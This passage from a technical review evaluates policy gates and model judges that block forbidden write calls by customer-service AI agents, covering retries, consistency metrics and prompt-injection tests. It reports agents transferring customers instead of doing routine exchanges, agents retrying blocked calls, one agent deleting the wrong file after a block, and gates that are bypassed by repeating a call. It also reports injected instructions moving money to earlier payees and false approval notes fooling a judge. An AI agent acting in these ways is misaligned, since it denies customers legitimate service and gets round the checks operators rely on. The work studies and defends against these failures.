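The large telecom gain required both the graph and a separate model to track the agent's place in it. Telecom support suits this method unusually well because troubleshooting follows a fixed order of diagnosing, instructing and verifying. The second model also advises the agent before it has done anything wrong, so these figures don't measure the effect of feedback after a block on its own. This adviser is also a language model, so its advice can be wrong.

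### How agents respond to refusals

Agents sometimes give up when the remedy is simple. In the NOMOS run described earlier, a failed booking had used up the customer's confirmation. The refusal named the confirmation rule, so the agent only had to ask her to confirm again. Instead, it told her that the request "was blocked by our automated policy gate" and quoted the rule's identifier in its handover note to a human.

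Agents sometimes give up even when no gate has blocked them. He et al. found that Claude Opus 4.6, running without a guardrail, transferred the customer to a human in 23 retail tasks that required a write. In one task, it identified the customer, the order and the product over 11 lookups, several of them repeats, then transferred the customer instead of completing a routine exchange.

Other agents keep retrying after a block. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' gate repeatedly rejected gpt-4o-mini's retries, and the agent failed all five runs. Yu and colleagues describe two runs in which Llama-3.3-70B kept attempting writes until the conversation exceeded its 131,000-token context. The gate blocked all 82 attempts. Both runs were on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, and its software scored them as successful attacks even though no malicious call had run.

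How persistent an agent is after a block seems to depend on the model. One AgentDojo attack on a Slack workspace involves three calls, which invite an outsider, add him to a channel, and then remove him. Llama issued all three in 11 runs, although the gate refused each one. Gemma, the 26-billion-parameter model in Yu and colleagues' main tests, never issued all three.

The worst response to a block is to substitute a different action that the gate happens to allow. In another AgentDojo run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate wrongly refused, and the agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had asked for. The gate allowed this because the file number again matched a list number in the user's request. A false block usually just delays the user, but this one led to the loss of the wrong file.

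These are individual cases, so they show what can happen after a refusal but not how often.

### How much retries help

Winston and colleagues allow three replanning attempts and then return control to the user. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

which is 87.5% when *p* is 0.5 and about 49% when *p* is 0.2.

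Real attempts aren't independent, because they share a conversation. On each retry, the model's input contains the same policy and customer messages, plus its own earlier mistakes, so whatever misled it the first time may well mislead it again. Suppose that half of all blocks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of recovery per attempt, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.1. A single attempt still succeeds half the time on average. Three attempts succeed on 99.9% of the easy blocks but only 27.1% of the hard ones, for an average of 63.5%, compared with 87.5% if attempts were independent. The dependence can also help the agent, since a refusal that names the missing step should make the next attempt better.

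For the traveller with the uninsured ticket, more attempts at cancelling are worse than useless. The agent should explain the rule to her, and every further cancellation call gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. This matters most when a model extracts the facts. Suppose the extraction goes wrong in the customer's favour in 5% of checks (an invented figure), and the errors are independent. The original call and three retries then have a

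$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

chance of getting a forbidden cancellation through. Repetition can't wear down a gate that reads the database, because the same call gets the same answer until the data change.

Some designs avoid endless loops by eventually letting a blocked call through. Kang and colleagues' software stops the first unauthorized write after each customer message and sends the agent a correction, but then switches the gate off until the customer's next message. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get past the gate by ignoring the correction and immediately repeating the call. The block-and-warn mode that Elkoussy and Perez tested has the same weakness. An operator who wants a guarantee should end the agent's turn when the retries run out, as Winston and colleagues do.

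### What a fixed check holds constant

Winston and colleagues conclude that their method provides enforcement "independent of agent reasoning variability". To see how far this is true, write the gate's verdict as

$$v = G(E, c, F)$$

where *E* is the encoding, *c* is the proposed call and *F* is the set of facts. A deterministic gate *G* gives the same verdict whenever these three inputs are the same. (A solver with a time limit is a partial exception, since a busy computer may time out on a query that it would normally finish.) But each input can change from run to run, and so can the agent's reaction to the verdict.

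The most obvious difference between runs is in the calls the agent proposes. Even at a sampling temperature of zero, an agent may look up a reservation before cancelling it in one run and skip the lookup in the next. The simulated customer's wording also varies. The gate has no influence on this variation until the agent proposes a call.

The facts vary between runs if a model extracts them. In Winston and colleagues' system, GPT-4o extracts them from a conversation that the agent helped to write. If the agent has wrongly told the customer that the airline cancelled her flight, GPT-4o reads that statement when it extracts the airline's status. So the agent's reasoning can still affect the verdict, though less directly than without a gate.

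The encoding varies only if someone regenerates it, but the differences can be serious. Yu and colleagues compiled the same travel policy twice with the same model, taking a majority vote over five samples each time. One version let the agent create a calendar event only if the user had named its details. The other checked only that the user had asked for some change. In a test of the looser version, an attacker's hotel booking got into the calendar because the user's request to send an email satisfied the check. The stricter version blocked the same call when Yu and colleagues replayed it. Freezing the encoding, as Winston and colleagues do, removes this variation.

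Finally, the agent can replan differently in two runs that reach the same block with the same facts. It may apologize and explain in one run, and transfer the customer or try again in the other.

So a fixed gate removes none of these sources of variation, but it always gives the same verdict for the same encoding, call and facts. If the encoding is correct and the facts are true, the gate stops every forbidden call that reaches it, but this doesn't guarantee that the customer gets what she needs. He and colleagues ran five rounds of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini at temperature zero. Without a guardrail, the agent broke an encoded rule 30.6 times per round on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. With SOTERIA, it broke none in any round, but its success rate still varied, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points compared with 5.9 without a guardrail.

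Consistent results may not require a fixed verdict. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a version of PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and judges each write call. The agent succeeded in all five runs on 38.0% of the airline tasks with the model as judge and 32.0% with the fixed gate, a difference that could easily be chance. With a locally hosted model as judge, the figure was 16.0%, significantly below the gate's. A good enough judge can apparently match fixed rules on ordinary customers, but the operator then depends on that model's quality and pays for an extra model call at every write.

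### What the solver gate changed

Winston and colleagues tested their solver gate with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, running each of the 50 airline tasks four times with the gate and four times without. The gate lowered the share of the agent's write calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but it also reduced the number of correct write calls.

If invalid calls fell from about half of all calls to 29%, the ratio of invalid to correct calls fell from about 1 to 0.41. The number of correct calls also fell, so the gate must have cut invalid calls by roughly 60% or more.

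Winston and colleagues present this as a reduction in policy violations, but they never define "invalid". Their figure shows the valid and invalid calls alongside the number of *expected* write calls, and they describe the change as higher precision and lower recall. This makes sense only if they scored each call against the benchmark's list of the writes that a correct run should contain. On that reading, booking the wrong flight would count as invalid even if the policy allows the booking, and an expected cancellation would count as valid even if the agent never got the customer's "yes". The 29% is therefore not the share of calls that broke the policy and got past the solver, and many of the remaining invalid calls may be ordinary mistakes that no policy gate should block.

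Task success was about the same in both conditions, slightly higher with the gate, but consistency differed more. As *k* went from 1 to 4, pass^k (the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed) fell by 26% with the gate and 40% without. These appear to be relative falls, which would make pass^4 74% of pass^1 with the gate and 60% without. Winston and colleagues give no margins of error, and results from four runs of 50 tasks could be quite noisy.

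### Which of the simple gates did the work

Reddy and colleagues repeated their experiment and audited each gate separately, so their results are more detailed. They were trying to prevent gpt-4o-mini's silent failures on the airline tasks. Their main set had four gates, which checked whether a reservation could be cancelled, whether a baggage change followed the allowance, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read a record before writing to it.

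With five runs per task, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But the repetition used the same 50 tasks, which were available to them when they wrote the gates, so it doesn't show how well the gates would handle new requests.

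If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly on tasks where they blocked something. It did, for both gpt-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-5.2:

| Model and tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| gpt-5.2, 18 tasks where a gate fired | 33.3% | 66.7% |
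| gpt-5.2, 32 tasks where none fired | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The small changes on tasks where no gate fired are probably noise. The table also gives a rough idea of how well agents recover after a block. On tasks where gates fired, gpt-4o-mini still failed two-thirds of its runs with the gates on, while gpt-5.2 failed one-third. This is consistent with a better model making better use of a refusal, but the comparison is loose because the gates fired on different sets of tasks for the two models.

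Overall, gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for that gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test, so they treat the gain as only suggestive. On three tasks where a gate fired, gpt-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them.

The audit covered the four gates in the main set and a fifth, for basic economy tickets, that had been left out. A block counted as correct if the benchmark's expected solution also avoids the blocked call.

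| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was as deterministic as the others, but it was almost always wrong, repeating the same mistake each time. When Reddy and colleagues removed the five gates one at a time, success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any other. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from encoding the cancellation rule well.

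One task shows why that gate helped so much. In it, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across the gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 configurations, agents with the gate succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded in at most 1 of 16. The gate reads the real booking time from the database, and once it blocks the cancellation, the agent's only sensible response is to decline the request. Writing the rule in capital letters in the prompt probably wouldn't help here, because the model is wrong about the booking time, not the rule. In less deceptive tasks, a more forceful prompt might prevent some of the failures that the gate prevents, but Reddy and colleagues did not test one.

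They also tested gates where they expected no benefit. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, and on eight retail tasks success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, which is within the noise. Most of that drop came from a bug in the gates, which blocked corrected retries that the tools would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark where bad calls generally return errors, a gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions never fired in 200 test cases, and success went from 52.5% without it to 51.0% with it. By contrast, on eight airline tasks chosen because they were rich in silent violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4.

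### Consistency that comes from refusing

The simple gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent, raising its chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task from 8.0% to 26.0%. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the airline tasks, where the ratio of pass^5 to pass^1 rose from 0.51 to 0.67 with NOMOS. A gate can raise this ratio without helping the agent complete any task, so a higher ratio alone does not show that gates make agents more reliable.

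The agent in the earlier example has an even chance on every task, so its pass^1 is 50% and its pass^4 is only 6.25%. Suppose the right outcome is to refuse the customer's request in half of the tasks and to make a change in the other half. With a gate that blocks every write call, the agent would pass all the refusal tasks, because nothing in the database changes, and fail all the others. Its pass^1 would still be 50%, but its pass^4 would rise to 50%. By this measure the agent would be perfectly consistent, although it could no longer book, change or cancel anything.

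The airline benchmark is close to this example. Kang and colleagues classify 24 of its 50 tasks as requests the agent must refuse and 26 as changes it must make. They tested GPT-5.4 with no guard, with the code guards from Zwerdling and colleagues, with PolicyGuard, and with their own step-by-step guidance.

| Guard | All tasks: pass^1 | All tasks: pass^4 | Refusals: pass^1 | Refusals: pass^4 | Changes: pass^1 | Changes: pass^4 |
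|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 46.0% | 86.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| Code guards | 57.5% | 52.0% | 96.9% | 87.5% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 58.0% | 100% | 100% | 44.2% | 19.2% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 77.5% | 62.0% | 97.9% | 91.7% | 58.7% | 34.6% |

The code guards lowered average success but raised pass^4. They halved the agent's success on permitted changes, probably through false blocks, but pass^4 for changes did not fall because the agent had completed the lost tasks only some of the time. PolicyGuard didn't reduce success on permitted changes or make it more consistent. For both the code guards and PolicyGuard, the whole gain in pass^4 came from refusals. Only the step-by-step guidance increased the number of permitted changes that GPT-5.4 completed in all four runs, and that number was still just 9 of 26.

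The table below compares the other consistency results. The last column is the all-runs figure divided by the average, so a value of 1 means every task either always succeeds or always fails.

| Test | Average success, without → with gate | All runs succeed, without → with gate | Ratio, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues, GPT-4.1, airline, 4 runs | similar | not given as figures | 0.60 → 0.74 |
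| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini, airline, 5 runs | 29.6% → 42.0% | 8.0% → 26.0% | 0.27 → 0.62 |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma, airline, 5 runs | 39.2% → 47.6% | 20.0% → 32.0% | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama, airline, 5 runs | 22.8% → 46.8% | 14.0% → 44.0% | 0.61 → 0.94 |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma, retail, 4 runs | 52.4% → 50.2% | 24.6% → 22.8% | 0.47 → 0.45 |

Gemma's gain in pass^k on the airline tasks was statistically significant for k = 2, 3 and 4, but not for k = 1 or 5. There was no gain on the retail tasks, most of which require a change.

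Llama's airline result is the closest to what a gate that blocks everything would produce, though it also looks the most impressive. Llama made 413 write calls in 250 runs without a gate and 28 with one. By Kang and colleagues' count, an agent that never made a write call could pass up to 48% of the airline tasks, and could pass them in every run. Llama with the gate passed 46.8%. Most of its failures without the gate were probably forbidden changes, and preventing those is worth a lot to an airline. But the gate would have done very little for a customer with a legitimate request for a change.

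## Judging whether the checks work

To decide whether to rely on a gate, an operator needs to know how many forbidden calls still run, how many permitted calls the gate blocks, and whether customers get what the policy entitles them to. The first is the easiest to improve, and it means little without the other two.

### What to measure

Suppose 100 customers each ask for one change, and the agent attempts all 100. The policy permits 60 of the changes and forbids 40. If a check blocks a change, the agent declines the request. The figures in this table are invented.

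| Gate | Forbidden calls that ran | Permitted calls blocked | Customers handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60 |
| Blocks everything | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 40 |
| Careful but imperfect | 2 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 95 |

The gate that blocks every call has a perfect violation score, but it serves customers worse than having no gate. The careful gate is clearly the best choice, even though it lets through two forbidden calls, or 3.4% of the 59 calls that run.

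An agent can pass the benchmark while breaking the policy, so evaluations need a second measure of task success. Yu and colleagues also report "safe completion", the share of runs that pass and contain no violation. On the retail tasks, 52 of the 239 runs that passed without a gate contained at least one violation.

The operator should also measure consistency, separately for requests the agent must refuse and changes it must make, because a gate can raise the overall consistency score just by refusing more. Measurements of delay and cost should include the extra conversation after the gate blocks an action.

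A low violation rate takes many calls to establish. If *n* independent calls contain no violations, the highest true rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An operator needs about 300 calls with no violations to claim a violation rate below 1%. When Llama-3.3-70B ran the airline tasks behind the NOMOS gate, it made 28 write calls, two of them violations. The observed violation rate is 7.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 22.6%. The real uncertainty is larger because calls from repeated runs of the same 50 tasks aren't independent.

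### Who wrote the yardstick

SOTERIA achieved what He and colleagues call 100% conformance. They scored it by the same formulas that SOTERIA's monitor enforces, so a lower score would have meant that the monitor had a bug, a call had bypassed it, or the agent had left a required step undone.

The score shows that the enforcement worked as designed with four models on 207 tasks, but it gives no evidence that the formulas match the airline's policy. If a formula is missing, the monitor allows a call that the policy forbids, and the scoring counts it as compliant. The corrections that He and colleagues made while auditing their results probably improved the formulas, but the final set may suit these tasks better than new ones.

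An independent reference would expose some of these errors. Someone who has not seen the gate's rules would write it from the English policy, and any call that the gate allows but the reference forbids would count as a violation. Omissions and misreadings in the gate's rules would then lower the score, unless the reference contained the same mistakes.

Yu and colleagues come closer to this. They wrote 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules by hand as a reference, then used them to check recordings of agents with and without the compiled NOMOS rules. The table gives the share of executed write calls that broke a reference rule. In the last column, one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes that the agent announced together.

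| Domain | Without gate | With NOMOS | Same comparison, one "yes" for several changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 36.8% → 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 13.6% → 5.3% |

Measured against the retail reference's original nine rules, the gate cut violations from 27.7% to 3.3%. An audit then found three violations that the reference had missed: a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. When Yu and colleagues added a rule for each fault, the rate with the gate doubled to 6.9%, although the gate had not changed. NOMOS had no rule for either fault. It would have scored close to perfect against its own rules, which is how SOTERIA was scored.

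Even this reference is only partly independent, because the same group wrote both the reference and the list of conditions that the compiled rules use. For example, both rule sets wrongly forbid cabin changes on basic economy tickets. Excluding the calls that count as violations only because of this mistake lowers the airline rate without a gate to 63.5%, so the mistake hardly affects the comparison. Clauses missing from the reference may matter more. The audit included 100 write calls that the reference had passed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging them against the full policy, flagged 14 under clauses that the reference lacks, such as the ban on changing a trip's destination. The judge made many mistakes, so some of the 14 may comply with the policy.

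Across the whole audit, the judge and the reference agreed on half of the calls, no better than chance. Most of their disagreements about the encoded clauses were over what counts as confirmation. An operator has to settle such questions before measuring anything, or a change of interpretation could be mistaken for a change in safety.

The labels on the tasks can be just as unstable. Kang, Yu and Hwang sorted the same 114 telecom tasks into refusals and changes differently in two papers. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) labels 88 as refusals and 26 as changes, and GPT-5.4 without a guard succeeds in all four runs on 9% of the refusals and 54% of the changes. *PolicyGuide* labels 43 as refusals and 71 as changes, and the same agent's success rates are 44% and 4%. The overall score is 19.3% in both papers, but the classification determines whether the agent appears worse at refusing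 or at making changes.

### What NOMOS's gate missed, and what it wrongly refused

Most of the violations that remained with NOMOS come from gaps that a person could find and fill. All three airline violations concern baggage charges. Of the 40 retail violations, 21 fall under the two clauses that the gate lacked. Another 14 concern confirmation, mainly because the compiled confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. In the last five, the agent changed an order without looking it up first.

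The gate reduced violations differently in the two domains. Airline agents made a third as many write calls with the gate, because it blocked 226 attempts. In retail, the number of write calls barely changed, so the drop in violations there can't come from the agent doing less.

Safe completion rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks it rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, even though ordinary task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. If one "yes" can cover several changes, rather than each change requiring its own, the retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from noise.

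False blocks are harder to count. Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over successful runs that had no gate and had the judge review each refusal. The judge labeled 21 of the 43 airline refusals and 36 of the 66 retail refusals as mistakes. But whether 48 of these 57 were mistakes again depends on how much one "yes" covers. Checking the other nine against the records showed that the gate was right in six. The remaining three, and a fourth that the judge missed, are the wrongly refused cabin changes described earlier. About 9% of the airline refusals in this sample were therefore false blocks if the confirmation rule is read strictly, and about 50% if it is read loosely. Neither figure applies to all of the gate's refusals, because mistaken refusals are most likely to appear in successful runs.

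### Prompt injection and its cost to honest tasks

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on all four parts of AgentDojo, again with Gemma as the agent.

| Part of AgentDojo | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Honest tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
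| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

In 122 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent tried to make the call the attacker wanted, and the gate blocked it every time. The agent's caution therefore doesn't explain the banking result.

How many legitimate tasks NOMOS blocks depends on where their targets come from. Its main rule against injection allows a write only if the user named the target, such as the recipient or web address. The banking version also allows payees from the transaction history, and most legitimate banking tasks meet these conditions. But in Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both. It also blocks a banking task when the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account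 number appears only in the bill.

Injected instructions can also move money when the attack column shows zero. In 8 of the 288 banking runs, an injected instruction led to a payment to an earlier payee, which the gate allows. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments came to $41,250. Of that, $40,000 left the account in a task where the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo doesn't count these payments as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker, but the user might still consider them harmful.

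Other defences offer different trade-offs. This table compares several on the banking tasks, all with Gemma as the agent.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Choosing the tools in advance | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with rules written by a model for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
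| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as paying a bill "like last month". These requests don't name an account, so rules based on the request alone can't exclude the attacker's account. NOMOS takes its rule from a standing policy, which applies however the user phrases the request. However, there are only 16 benign banking tasks, and the difference between 70.8% and 62.5% is not statistically significant.

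The yardstick problem comes up here too. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each part of the benchmark, knowing what the attacks were. They also revised the banking policy after its confirmation clause blocked legitimate tasks, so the 70.8% probably overstates how well a first draft would do. However, three general rules blocked the attackers' calls for nine different goals, and the τ²-bench policies, which Yu and colleagues did not write, also greatly reduced violations.

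### Using a language model as the check

A language model can check conditions that are hard to encode, such as whether a customer has agreed to a change. In PolicyGuard, a model first turns the policy into a checklist for each write tool. When the agent proposes a write call, a second model reads the whole conversation, the policy and the checklist. It marks each item as met or not met, then either approves the call or blocks it and briefly tells the agent what to do next.

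Kang and colleagues argue that the airline policy needs this kind of check because 29 of its 43 requirements can't be verified from a call's arguments alone. Fewer requirements seem to need it, because they classify 10 of the 29 as requiring only an earlier lookup, such as the customer's cabin class, and a gate that reads the database can check those. The other 19, or 44% of the policy, depend on the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of the judge without a checklist, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change.

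The PolicyGuard evaluation used the same model as agent and judge and ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times. The costs per conversation are the reported totals divided by these 200 runs.

| Model | Succeeded in all four runs | Median wait for an approved call | Average time per task | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 7.9 s | 32.4 → 45.3 s | 5.4 → 6.5 cents |
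| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 11.3 s | 38.7 → 57.7 s | 23.5 → 25.1 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 19.2 s | 67.5 → 112.3 s | 9.2 → 9.9 cents |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused correctly in every run of all 24 refusal tasks. The overall gain, pooled over the three models, is statistically significant, but the change on tasks that require a write is not. The fixed check in this comparison, the code guards from Zwerdling and colleagues, helped GPT-5.4 but cut Claude's score from 72% to 58% by blocking legitimate changes. Those guards have no access to the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how a fixed check that could use customer messages would perform.

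The judge adds about a cent to each conversation, so most operators would probably mind the delay more than the cost. With GPT-5.4-mini as a cheaper judge for GPT-5.4, the median wait fell to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs dropped from 58% to 52%. A NOMOS decision takes about three microseconds. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of check on the airline tasks with the same agent. Conversations averaged 20.1 seconds without any check, 21.3 seconds with NOMOS and 37.1 seconds with their version of PolicyGuard.

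#### Where the model judge goes wrong

One customer told the agent, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The Gemini judge blocked the change because the reply was not the literal word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four runs without the judge, but in only one with it. The mixed outcome also shows that the same request can succeed in one run and fail in another, although differences in the conversations may have contributed.

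The judge can also accept false claims from the agent. In one Claude run, the judge approved a call after the agent falsely claimed that the customer's gift card could cover a fare difference. The booking tool rejected the payment, so no harm resulted, but a permissive tool would have let it through. A fixed gate that read the card's balance would have caught the error.

Some errors start in the checklist. Kang and colleagues compared their checklist with the policy by hand and found that it covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. It left out the rule that a passenger can't change cabin after flying part of the trip, and it listed three free bags instead of four for gold members in business class. The judge also has the original policy, so it may catch such mistakes, but it isn't guaranteed to.

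Deception weakens the judge somewhat. Kang and colleagues had simulated customers claim that a supervisor had already approved their requests. With PolicyGuard, the number of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four runs fell from 24 to 21, while without it the number stayed at 18. False notes of approval inserted into tool results lowered the number from 24 to 22 with PolicyGuard and from 18 to 16 without it. The judge still helped under both attacks, but a few scripted deceptions can't establish how it would do against someone who keeps trying new ones.

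#### Guidance before the write call

PolicyGuard, like most gates, acts only when the agent proposes a write call. PolicyGuide, described earlier, has a model track the agent's progress through a graph of the policy after every customer message. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four runs shows where this helps:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
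| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. An agent can skip a diagnostic step long before it proposes a write call, and some telecom repairs involve no write call by the agent. A check on write calls will miss these failures, whether it uses a solver or a language model. PolicyGuide's extra help requires a model call for every customer message, even when the agent only needs to answer a question.

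A fixed gate works best when the rule depends on stored data, calls are frequent and someone may be trying to deceive the agent. A model judge is better suited to rules that depend on what people said, provided that a few seconds' delay is acceptable and an occasional wrong verdict does little damage. An operator could use both and run a call only if both approve it. That would catch more forbidden calls, but the customer would also face false blocks from both.

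### How far the results carry over

The mix of requests strongly affects whether a guard appears to help. About half of the airline tasks call for a refusal, compared with 7 of the 114 retail tasks. Readers can use the airline results in the PolicyGuide paper to estimate how GPT-5.4 would do with a different mix, assuming that its success rate on each kind of request stays the same.

| Guard | Average success, 48% of requests forbidden (the benchmark) | Average success, 5% forbidden (estimate) |
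|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Code guards | 58% | 25% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 78% | 61% |

If few requests were forbidden, the code guards would nearly halve the agent's success rate, because they block so many legitimate changes. Before using the benchmark's figures, an airline would need to know what share of the requests it receives are forbidden and how much harm each kind of error does.

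The strongest agents in these customer-service tests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early 2026. Newer models may need less correction on ordinary requests. PolicyGuard raised scores by 16 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 12 for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score without a guard. With PolicyGuard on, Claude attempted four write calls in 96 runs of the refusal tasks. As violations become rarer, measuring how well a gate stops them will be harder with tests of this size.

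The customers in these tests are language models following English scripts. Kang and colleagues caution that live users, other languages, and medical or legal policies would each need separate testing. Outside researchers also can't fully repeat the NOMOS experiments, because Yu and colleagues have published their rules and reference but not the compiler or the gate.

An operator can get more relevant figures by running a gate on live traffic with blocking switched off and having staff who know the policy label a sample of the calls. The sample should include calls the gate would have approved, since a missing prohibition shows up only among those. This trial can't show how the agent responds to a block, so the operator still needs a limited test with blocking switched on.
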